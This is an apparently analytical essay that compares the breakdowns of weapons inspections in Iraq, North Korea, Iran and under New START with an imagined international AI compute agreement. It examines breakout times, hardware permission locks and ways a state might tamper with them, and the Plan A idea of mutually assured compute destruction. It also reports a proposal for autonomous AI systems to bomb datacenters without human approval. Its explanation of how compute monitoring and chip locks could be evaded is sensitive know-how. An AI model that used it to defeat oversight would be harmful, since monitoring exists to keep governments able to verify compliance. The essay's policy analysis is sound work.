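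The later refusals are harder to interpret. In July 1992, inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks, and the team that finally entered found nothing relevant. By 1998, the disputes were mostly about presidential palaces, security offices and documents. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. On 31 October 1998, Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. In mid-December, UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq had not kept a promise to resume full cooperation, and the inspectors left just before four days of American and British bombing. Iraq did not expel them, but for the next four years it refused entry to inspectors searching for banned weapons.

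By the time it left Iraq, UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. But Iraq claimed to have secretly destroyed many other weapons in 1991, and it had kept few records to prove it. An Iraqi air force document also implied that about 6,500 chemical bombs were missing from Iraq's accounts. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that without evidence to the contrary, inspectors had to treat these bombs as unaccounted for. He meant that Iraq's records were incomplete, but it was easy to think he meant that the bombs still existed.

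The inspectors had returned in November 2002. In under four months, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no hidden chemical or biological stockpile, but it did find missiles that could fly somewhat farther than allowed, which Iraq began destroying. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that it had seen no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The US government still took the gaps in Iraq's accounts and its record of obstruction as signs of concealment, and invaded on 20 March.

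The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with more than a thousand staff and the access of an occupying power, then searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Apart from some old munitions, it found no chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to think he might still be armed. People who took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons were right in 1991 but wrong in 2003.

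### North Korea, 1992 to 2010

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to admit IAEA inspectors took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Inspections began the following month and at first went fairly smoothly. North Korea said it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and had done so only once. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times.

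North Korea refused to let the agency visit or take samples from two waste sites that might have settled the question. American satellites had already found the sites, which North Korea had tried to camouflage. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection under a clause it had never used (International Peace Institute, 2010). North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

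During 1993 and 1994, North Korea still let inspectors maintain seals and cameras, which it described as preserving the "continuity of safeguards", according to an IAEA account in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The IAEA's director general warned in December 1993 that such limited checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record where each had been. The agency had wanted to measure selected rods to find out whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, or an earlier load had been used to make plutonium. Once the rods were mixed up, it could no longer do this.

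The United States considered bombing the reactor but negotiated a freeze instead. From late 1994, inspectors confirmed that the plants at the Yongbyon nuclear complex stood idle and that nobody had diverted the spent fuel, while North Korea put off accounting for the plutonium it had already made. The inspectors had no way to look for a secret programme outside the sites the freeze covered.

In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of having such a programme, based on enriching uranium, and the United States and its partners soon stopped the fuel oil deliveries promised under the freeze. In December, North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras, as the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records, and expelled the inspectors. In February 2003, satellite images showed signs of activity at the reactor, but without inspectors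 the agency could not confirm that it had restarted, according to UN News' *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea* (2003). The agency's board reported the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no measures. Six countries held talks, but North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out a second nuclear test the next month. The agency has since monitored the country by satellite, which can reveal quite a lot about a reactor. VOVWORLD's *Key North Korean nuclear reactor shut down for months* describes the agency's 2019 report that the Yongbyon reactor had apparently been off for three months.

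Satellites were less useful for activity under a roof. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors had been working at the complex 19 months earlier, and outside analysts had not recognised the plant in satellite images. North Korea did have a weapons programme while it was refusing access, and it had carried out six nuclear tests by 2017. The dispute began over how much plutonium the country had separated before 1992, and nobody outside it has established the amount.

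### Iran since 2021

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA could see much more of Iran's programme than ordinary safeguards allow. It monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and inspectors could visit the enrichment plants every day. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021.

As a stopgap, the two sides then agreed that the cameras would keep recording and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal until it returned to the deal. The agency could not watch them, but it hoped to use them later to reconstruct events. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. The agency could not install new cameras there until December, which left a gap in the record.

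On 8 June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove all this equipment, including 27 cameras. The IAEA warned the next day, in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), that it might be able to make up for an interruption of three to four weeks at most, but the interruption lasted far longer.

Iran's refusal was only partial. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow until June 2025, and they knew that Iran's declared plants contained more than 20,000 centrifuges. But they did not know how many others Iran had made and stored.

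On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing started. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kg of the 60 percent material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock could supply roughly ten.

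According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency told Iran in February 2026 that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been moving uranium or clearing rubble, and the agency could find out only by visiting. It also doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. Iran announced the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to examine it on the day the bombing began.

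Iran blames the attacks for the disruption. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said a request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November 2026 that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (quoted in The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*).

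Iran's fear has some basis, because attacks followed agency findings in both 2025 and 2026. But damage to facilities doesn't fully explain the lack of access, because the agency also couldn't visit the undamaged Tehran research reactor in the months before its June 2026 report. A state afraid of being bombed again and a state building a weapon might both refuse inspectors, and they would give the same public reason.

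Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in 2025, and a draft resolution to prevent it failed in the Security Council. An agreement reached in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled it in November. According to Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of the agency's latest report, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June 2026, but Trump declared it over three weeks later, on 8 July. Under the memorandum, a final deal would have settled what to do with the enriched uranium, for example diluting it under the agency's supervision.

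The agency circulated that report on 13 November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency as saying it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. This does not mean that Iran diverted any, but what Iran has done with its uranium remains unknown. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant twice in three months but had received no information about the status of any other declared facility.

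### Why a new count cannot replace the missing record

In November 2022, five months after its cameras came down, the IAEA reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that it could eventually set a new baseline count of centrifuges. The count would be uncertain, and more so the longer the gap in monitoring lasted. Even if Iran handed over every recording and document, inspectors would struggle to check its declared inventory for the months without cameras.

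The difficulty can be written as a sum:

stock on return = stock at the last check + items made since − items removed since.

Suppose a country had 1,000 centrifuges at the last check, shows inspectors 1,500 when they come back, and says it made 500 in between. The count is consistent with that, but it would also be consistent with the country having made 2,000 and hidden 1,500. Inspectors can't work out from the count alone how many centrifuges were made and how many were hidden. Cameras in the workshop would have recorded production separately, which is why their loss matters so much.

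The possible error also grows with the length of the gap. If the workshops could make 100 centrifuges a month, inspectors could miss up to 100 after a one-month gap and up to 3,600 after a three-year gap. Purchase records for special steel or carbon fibre might narrow the range, but the inspected state would hold many of those records too.

Enriched uranium is somewhat easier to account for than centrifuges. In its 2025 report, the IAEA wrote that it would not be able to restore its record of centrifuges, whereas its loss of continuity over the uranium stockpile "urgently needs to be addressed". Before the bombing, inspectors had measured most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, so they know what to look for and could weigh and sample whatever Iran showed them. Finding all 440.9 kg would remove much of the worry about that stock. If only 400 kg turned up, inspectors would have to decide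 whether the other 40.9 kg was under rubble or in a hidden store, and even a careful investigation might never settle it.

A gap also hurts a state that has nothing to hide. Iraq had destroyed the chemical weapons that inspectors were still asking about in 2003. But it had done so in secret and kept few records, so it could not prove they were gone, even when it finally let inspectors in.

### New START and the view from above

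New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and visa rules kept Russian inspectors from travelling to America. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases after helping Ukraine attack them with drones, and Iran later made a similar argument.

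Satellites could still show missile silos, submarines in port and heavy bombers, which are large and hard to hide, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors used to choose a missile at a base, have the host open its front section, and count the warheads inside. Covers hid the warheads' design. Without those visits, each side could count the other's launchers much more confidently than its warheads.

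In its January 2023 report to Congress, the State Department said it could not certify that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. This was an intelligence estimate, but it ruled out the most alarming possibility, a large and rapid build-up. The United States responded in kind, withholding its own data and notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway. No public evidence has shown a large breach. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

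### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention was supposed to deal with this kind of suspicion. Since 1997, any member has been able to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can use managed access to protect secrets. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

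No member has ever made such a request, despite serious suspicions. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, but inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration. Reports of chemical attacks continued for years, and members relied on fact-finding missions and repeated questions to the Syrian government. After that government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected with the programme, compared with the 27 the old government had declared.

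States may have made no requests partly because they were reluctant to challenge a state with a powerful protector, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Syria, for example, had Russia's protection. A government that requests an inspection also risks exposing its intelligence sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it was cleared. After nearly 30 years without a request, the first one would look like an extraordinary accusation. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but the lack of requests can't show whether it did.

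### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access refused | What outsiders could still establish | Main response | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Trucks and documents | That Iraq was hiding something specific | Security Council pressure | A real nuclear weapons programme |
| Iraq, 1998–2003 | Sensitive sites, then the whole country until 2002 | Past destruction, with gaps in the accounts | Bombing, then invasion | No weapons stockpiles |
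| North Korea, 1993–94 | Two waste sites and the reactor's fuel history | Seals and cameras intact at some plants | Threats, then a negotiated freeze | Weapons programme confirmed, early plutonium still unknown |
| North Korea, 2002 and 2009 | All access | Signs of reactor activity from satellites | Talks, with sanctions after nuclear tests | Nuclear tests and an enrichment plant |
| Iran, 2021–26 | Workshops first, then nearly all facilities | Stock at the last check, damage and vehicle traffic | Resolutions, sanctions and military attacks | Unknown |
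| New START, 2022–26 | Bases with nuclear weapons | Launchers, but not warheads on each missile | Matching suspension of data | No public evidence of a large breach |

How harshly other countries responded to a state did not depend on how much access inspectors had lost there. In early 2003, UNMOVIC was carrying out several inspections a day in Iraq and finding no weapons stockpile, while North Korea had expelled every inspector and was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States invaded Iraq but sought talks with North Korea, which could have devastated Seoul with artillery and may already have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

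The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board has done so at very different speeds. It reported North Korea in 1993 on the same day it found non-compliance. It reported Iran in September 2026, nearly 15 months after its finding in June 2025. The British government defended the delay as patience, but said it had not improved Iran's cooperation. The board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China were among the opponents, and either can veto new penalties in the Security Council. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) describes both as unlikely to support such penalties.

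A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose a government thinks a rival has a 20 percent chance of cheating, and that cheats refuse inspectors nine times in ten. A refusal raises that chance to 69 percent if honest states refuse one time in ten, but to only 27 percent if honest states under threat of attack refuse six times in ten. Iraq and Iran both refused while under bombing or the threat of it, so their refusals were weaker evidence than they would have been in peacetime.

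Nobody knows how often a refusal conceals a weapon. Historians remember these cases because they led to wars, nuclear tests or the collapse of a treaty, while disputes that two governments settle quietly, like the one over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, rarely attract attention. The share of famous refusals that concealed a weapon therefore does not give the odds for the next one. A better estimate would need a list of all refusals under many treaties, and the outcome of some, such as Iran's, is still unknown.

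## When a monitored datacenter goes dark

No datacenter has gone dark under an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. The evidence on what would happen consists of scenarios, draft treaty text, strategic arguments and some calculations of how fast chips work.

Suppose the sensors, cameras and network taps at a monitored datacenter all stop reporting at the same time. A digger may have cut the cable. The operator may have unplugged the devices in a dispute over what they record, or the government may have begun a prohibited training run. The inspectorate would lose the same signals in each case, and a government planning a violation would have good reason to make the outage look like a fault.

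The verifier would still have the last chip count, the floor plan and the serial numbers. Satellites could show whether the site was still giving off heat, which at about 140 megawatts is hard to hide. A meter at a substation outside the operator's control could show how much power the site was drawing. The verifier could therefore tell whether most of the chips were running, but not which computations they were doing.

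It would lose track of the chips themselves more slowly. If a truck can carry 100 servers, the operator would need 125 truckloads to move all 12,500, or about 18 a day for a week. Satellites might show the trucks but not their contents. Chips can't train anything while they're on a truck, though, so an operator rushing to finish a training run would probably leave them in place.

### Seven hours or 29 days

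The verifier's next concern is how much the site could do before anyone intervened:

breakout time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

The 100,000 chips at the imaginary site would take about 7 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and 29 days to reach 10²⁶, as calculated earlier. The table compares these times with the deadlines that Scher and colleagues propose for resolving a dispute.

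| Time since the signal stopped | Most the site could have computed | What happens at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10²² FLOP | A new training run would have needed approval |
| 42 minutes | 10²³ FLOP | Further training of a model older than the agreement reaches its limit |
| 7 hours | 10²⁴ FLOP | A new training run reaches its limit |
| 36 hours | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The accused state must have acknowledged the complaint |
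| 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The accused state must have explained itself |
| 29 days | 10²⁶ FLOP | A new run reaches the higher cap used as an example earlier |

If the other side found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Even if the council agreed at once, inspectors would enter on the sixth day, when the site could have done 20 times the permitted amount of computing. A government could request the inspection immediately, without waiting for an explanation, but the 24 hours alone are more than three times the breakout time. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines that are short by treaty standards (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply) and hoped governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

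The inspectorate would probably spend the first hours finding out whether its own equipment had failed. Resident inspectors could shorten this to minutes by walking to the hall and trying the door. Deciding to accuse another government would take longer, because ministers would want to hear from their intelligence agencies first.

However, breaking the limit would not necessarily give a state a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the dark site could repeat either run in a day and a half or less. A state that crossed the 10²⁴ limit overnight would have violated the agreement, but unless its algorithms were much better, it would have gained little beyond what was already available. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.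 The low limit also gives other governments some warning. If models became dangerous at around 10²⁶ FLOP, those governments would have weeks to respond to this site, provided the operator was starting from nothing.

### What the operator already has

The operator is unlikely to have to train a model from scratch. It already has the model behind its chatbot, and it might have a lawful training run close to the cap that it could finish in days.

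Some dangerous uses need no further training. If the chatbot's model were good enough to do AI research, the operator could switch the 60,000 chips serving customers to research tasks as soon as the monitoring stopped. The breakout time would then be close to zero, and other governments would have only until the research produced results to respond. Scher and colleagues want a halt before such models exist, partly because once they do, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive checks.

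Better algorithms shorten the estimate too. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A capability that took the site 29 days to reach at the start would take about 10 days after one year and 3 after two. This is one reason their draft would ban research into more efficient training.

More chips also shorten the breakout time, proportionally if the training run can use them all efficiently. If the number of chips grew a hundredfold while the agreement was in force, the 29 days would shrink to about 7 hours. Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, in which case a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and the political will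 to enforce it.

### Repairs, backups and a visible shutdown

The cheapest precaution is to make accidental blackouts rare by giving each site a second monitoring link. Suppose an agreement covered 40 large sites, each with one link that failed for 12 hours once a year. The inspectorate would have 40 blackouts a year to investigate, nearly all of them harmless. If each site had a second, equally reliable link, and the two failed independently, some site would lose both at once only about once in nine years. A total blackout would then be a serious warning. The failures would not be fully independent, since an earthquake or a faulty software update could disable both links, so the backup should use a different route and a different supplier's equipment.

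The parties could also agree on a repair deadline in advance. To protect a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site of this size, the deadline would have to be well under seven hours. It would also have to apply to the combined length of all outages, because an operator could pause a secret run when the devices started working again and continue it during the next outage. Ten outages of 50 minutes each would give the operator more than eight hours.

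An operator who missed the deadline would have to shut the chips down until the monitoring worked again, which is already the fallback in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would normally confirm that the machines stayed off, but at a dark site that confirmation might have to come from outside. If the operator disconnected the site at its substation and the heat disappeared, satellite observations could show that most of the chips had stopped.

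Demanding a shutdown would help show why a government had refused entry. If it feared spies or an attack, it could still switch the site off without letting anyone in. If it also refused to do that, it would have to explain why it needed the chips running. If the operator could rent out each chip for $2 an hour, a shutdown would cost it about $4.8 million a day, which an honest state could bear for a short dispute.

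If outsiders confirmed a shutdown only by measuring heat, they could miss 5,000 chips still running in one corner of the datacenter. Those chips would need about six days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the shutdown would still give inspectors enough time to arrive if the host was willing to admit them.

### Chips that need permission to run

None of this works if the operator keeps computing. A chip could instead be built to stop unless another government keeps giving it permission.

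The chip would contain a key for checking that government's signature. At regular intervals, the government would send a signed message allowing the chip to run for a fixed period. The message would include the chip's identity and a number that rises each time, so that the operator could not reuse an old message. If no valid message arrived before the period ended, the chip would stop working.

An operator can defeat a remote kill switch by cutting the cable, because the chip runs until it receives an order to stop. If the chip instead needs permission to keep running, cutting the cable would stop it, so a site that went dark would also soon go idle.

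The length of each permission would determine how much computing the operator could do after a cutoff. A one-day permission would allow up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the imaginary site, over the draft's limit. A 30-minute permission would allow about 7 × 10²² FLOP, under the limits for both new and further training. Short permissions would be easy to supply, because 100,000 chips would need only about 56 messages a second. But a half-hour network failure would then stop every chatbot and business service at the site.

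Scher and colleagues describe a version in which manufacturers build locks into all new AI chips and several governments must approve the chips' continued use. If a country withdrew from the agreement, the others could stop approving its chips. They mention this only as an option. Their main text refers to remote deactivation, which the Executive Council could order if it were unable to verify compliance. But the United States or China could apparently veto an order to disable its own chips. Permission messages avoid this problem because either side could withhold them without a vote.

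The chips would also have to resist tampering by a government that owned the building. The government could try to replace the key, stop the chip's internal clock or bypass the lock altogether, and it could test its method on a few chips before using it on the rest. Chips already in use would lack a secure lock unless engineers found a way to add one. For existing datacenters, governments would have to rely on other forms of pressure for at least the first few years.

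### Sanctions and force under the draft agreement

MIRI's draft lists trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as the usual first steps. These measures could discourage a government from going dark. They would do little to interrupt a run in progress, because the datacenter would already have its chips and sanctions usually take months to have much effect.

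Article XII would allow a state, as a last resort, to take what the draft calls Protective Actions. The state could sabotage a project by hacking, seize chips or bomb a datacenter. It would need credible evidence that someone was working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

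When a site goes dark, it is hard to say what would count as credible evidence. Blocking the monitors would breach the draft's verification article, but it would not prove that anyone was training a model. The draft presumes that developers are aiming at superintelligence if their work is unauthorised and exceeds the limits, but the verifier could no longer check whether those conditions were met. Negotiators could address this by stating that a blackout beyond the repair deadline, combined with a refusal to shut down, justifies specific responses.

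The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part. A nuclear-armed state whose datacenter had been bombed would decide for itself whether the attack was proportionate. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act anyway once they understood the danger, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and harder to misuse. The rules could make misuse harder, but attacking a nuclear power would not be much safer.

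A state might also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The state would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

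### Sabotage without a treaty

States might interfere with a rival's AI project even without an agreement. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states would sabotage a rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They might quietly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack the datacenter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that sabotage is easy enough that the major powers are already in this position.

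If they are right, a government that took its datacenter dark would escape inspection but could still be hacked or bombed. Covert sabotage would also let both sides avoid a public confrontation. But the saboteur would need to know which project to attack and whether the attack had worked, and both are harder to find out once monitoring stops. A rival might escalate to bombing simply because it could not tell that its hacking had succeeded.

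### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes making datacenters vulnerable on purpose. It gives the full scenario of Plan A, parts of which came up earlier. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario mainly as a recommendation, but also tries to predict what would follow if governments adopted it.

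According to *Introducing Plan A*, the deal is meant to work even between governments that expect each other to cheat. Each side could therefore audit the other's datacenters.

One argument for favouring growth in chips over growth in software is that guards can protect a building more easily than they can keep an algorithm secret. Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as large models that reason in readable text. But a government that left the deal would have far more chips to race with than it had when the deal began.

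One proposed answer is called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new datacenters in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission messages from the other. If China detected an American violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American datacenters, and the United States could do the same to China's.

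Location matters because neither country could easily defend a site near its rival. The owner could destroy its own equipment before leaving to keep the rival from stealing it. One author argues that this makes destruction more likely, possibly without any bombing. If the sites were far from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might successfully defend its own, or both might decide that an attack was too much trouble.

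Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips that the arrangement did not put at risk. In the scenario, the reserves would be divided roughly as the world's compute was before the deal. This division is meant to return both sides to something like their old positions if the deal breaks down, with much less compute than they had built together.

thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. Both depend on the threat of wrecking a rival's datacenters. MAIM, however, relies on weaknesses that already exist, whereas Plan A would create them by treaty and use audits to determine when one side had cheated. The violator could also expect to lose most of its datacenters, not just the project that broke the rules.

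### A larger stock and a faster collapse

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, is the most detailed criticism of this arrangement. It compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material piled inside a city while a fire burns outside. World compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

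If the explosion would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040. Better software would make this worse. Companies would publish new algorithms, but an international consortium would forbid using the dangerous ones, so a violator could start using them all at once.

Both speed estimates are extrapolations, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. How much they matter also depends on what would happen without the build-up. Forethought points out that if an AI race were almost certain to end in disaster anyway, making it faster would do little more harm. But if a lack of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the build-up could create a new danger.

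A rapid collapse would leave very little time to use the threat. If a response took several days, the violator might already have finished, or copied its models and algorithms to another site. It might also have disabled the chips' locks beforehand and flown in troops to protect its datacenters. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own sites abroad. It also wants AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, because a violator could otherwise use millions of them to search for those weaknesses.

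A third AI power would complicate the plan further. If Europe placed some of its datacenters near the United States and some near China, neither country could destroy all of them by itself. The United States would have to trust China to attack the ones near China, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

Forethought would first try the opposite approach of adding no more chips and letting capabilities grow slowly through software. If that proved too risky, governments could still add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. But software leaks more easily to covert projects, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall and is unsure which approach is safer. Its argument for keeping the easier-to-reverse option open is persuasive, at least until someone shows that the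 permission locks work.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because an attack would bring an equally terrible response. Forethought argues that the same reasoning would discourage enforcement of Plan A. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American datacenters and expect to lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. Destroying them might also leave China further behind, because in the scenario's figures for 2040 it has a little more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves.

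Enforcement would require more destruction over time. By the later years of the scenario, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought thinks these would make up most of the physical economy.

A simple calculation shows how this weakens the threat. Suppose enforcement would certainly stop a breakout. A government should then enforce only if

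chance that the breakout is real > cost of enforcement ÷ harm from a successful breakout.

In an invented example, if the possible harm is 100 and enforcement costs 20, a 20 percent chance of that harm is enough to justify action. If the economy becomes so dependent on AI that enforcement costs 60, the government would need to be at least 60 percent sure. A datacenter going dark might therefore justify a response in the first year but not in the tenth. The threshold would rise whenever the cost of enforcement grew faster than the harm.

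Forethought suggests that governments could eventually program highly reliable AI systems to bomb datacenters after a violation without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but remove the last chance to notice a false alarm. It would also conflict with the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

### Coercion, false alarms and the host countries

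A government could use the same threat for purposes unrelated to AI safety. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the example of a China that depends less on AI chips than the United States does, and might destroy both countries' compute because America would suffer more. A government could also threaten to withhold permission messages during a trade dispute. Leaders would foresee this before signing, and might prefer an uncertain danger from AI to a definite one from their main rival.

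False alarms would be harder to rule out than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. In a discussion below the essay, its author compares an AI alarm to hearing about a missile launch from a panel of experts who often disagree. A failed monitoring link would be even weaker evidence than a warning from that panel.

The newsletter writer Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the sites' vulnerability could encourage an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines and other weapons that can survive a first strike. Datacenters in Mongolia could not survive one, so a government that feared losing them might feel it had to act first, either by seizing the rival's sites or by starting a secret training run while it still had the chips.

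Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when both are sovereign states. Either could demand payment, security guarantees or a share of the technology, and a later government could tell the operators to leave. Mongolia would have particular reason to worry about becoming a target. It borders only China and Russia, so American data cables and replacement parts would have to cross the territory or airspace of one of them. Ten million H100s would also need about 14 gigawatts of power, many times the capacity of Mongolia's current grid, though newer chips would need less for the same work.

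The distribution of benefits might prevent a deal from being signed. Friedman argues that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but make the plan unacceptable in Washington. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China is unlikely to expect to fall far enough behind to need such an invasive agreement.

### Nobody is named to decide

The essay mainly criticizes Plan A for describing how governments would destroy each other's compute in much more detail than how they would settle a disagreement. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban.

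If a monitored datacenter went dark, governments would face the same problem with less time to bargain. Someone would have to decide whether the fault was genuine, whether the explanation was adequate and when to withhold permission. Either government could act on weak evidence if each decided for itself, but the suspected violator could block a response if both had to agree. An independent technical panel could at least establish facts such as when each device failed and whether the site was still drawing power. Governments would then decide how to respond.

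One of Plan A's authors replied to the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice. The author argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to work out everything else case by case. The author also invited critics to suggest a better institution and said the team would gladly adopt it. The reply gives a reason to prefer the plan to no agreement, but it offers no guidance to an official who must quickly decide how to respond when a datacenter goes dark.

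Another author concedes that if the deal collapsed and the larger stock of chips survived, the result could easily be more dangerous than if there had been no slowdown. The author therefore considers it essential to prepare to destroy the chips. This makes Plan A unusually dependent on its final threat, which is the part critics find hardest to believe.

The authors do not expect the arrangement to be stable. Friedman cites their estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, equivalent to a steady risk of about 6 percent a year. One author puts the risk of breakdown at about 50 percent, and the chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or be on course to, at around 20 percent. This author thinks covert projects would lead to somewhat worse outcomes, but still considers breakdown the bigger and more neglected danger.

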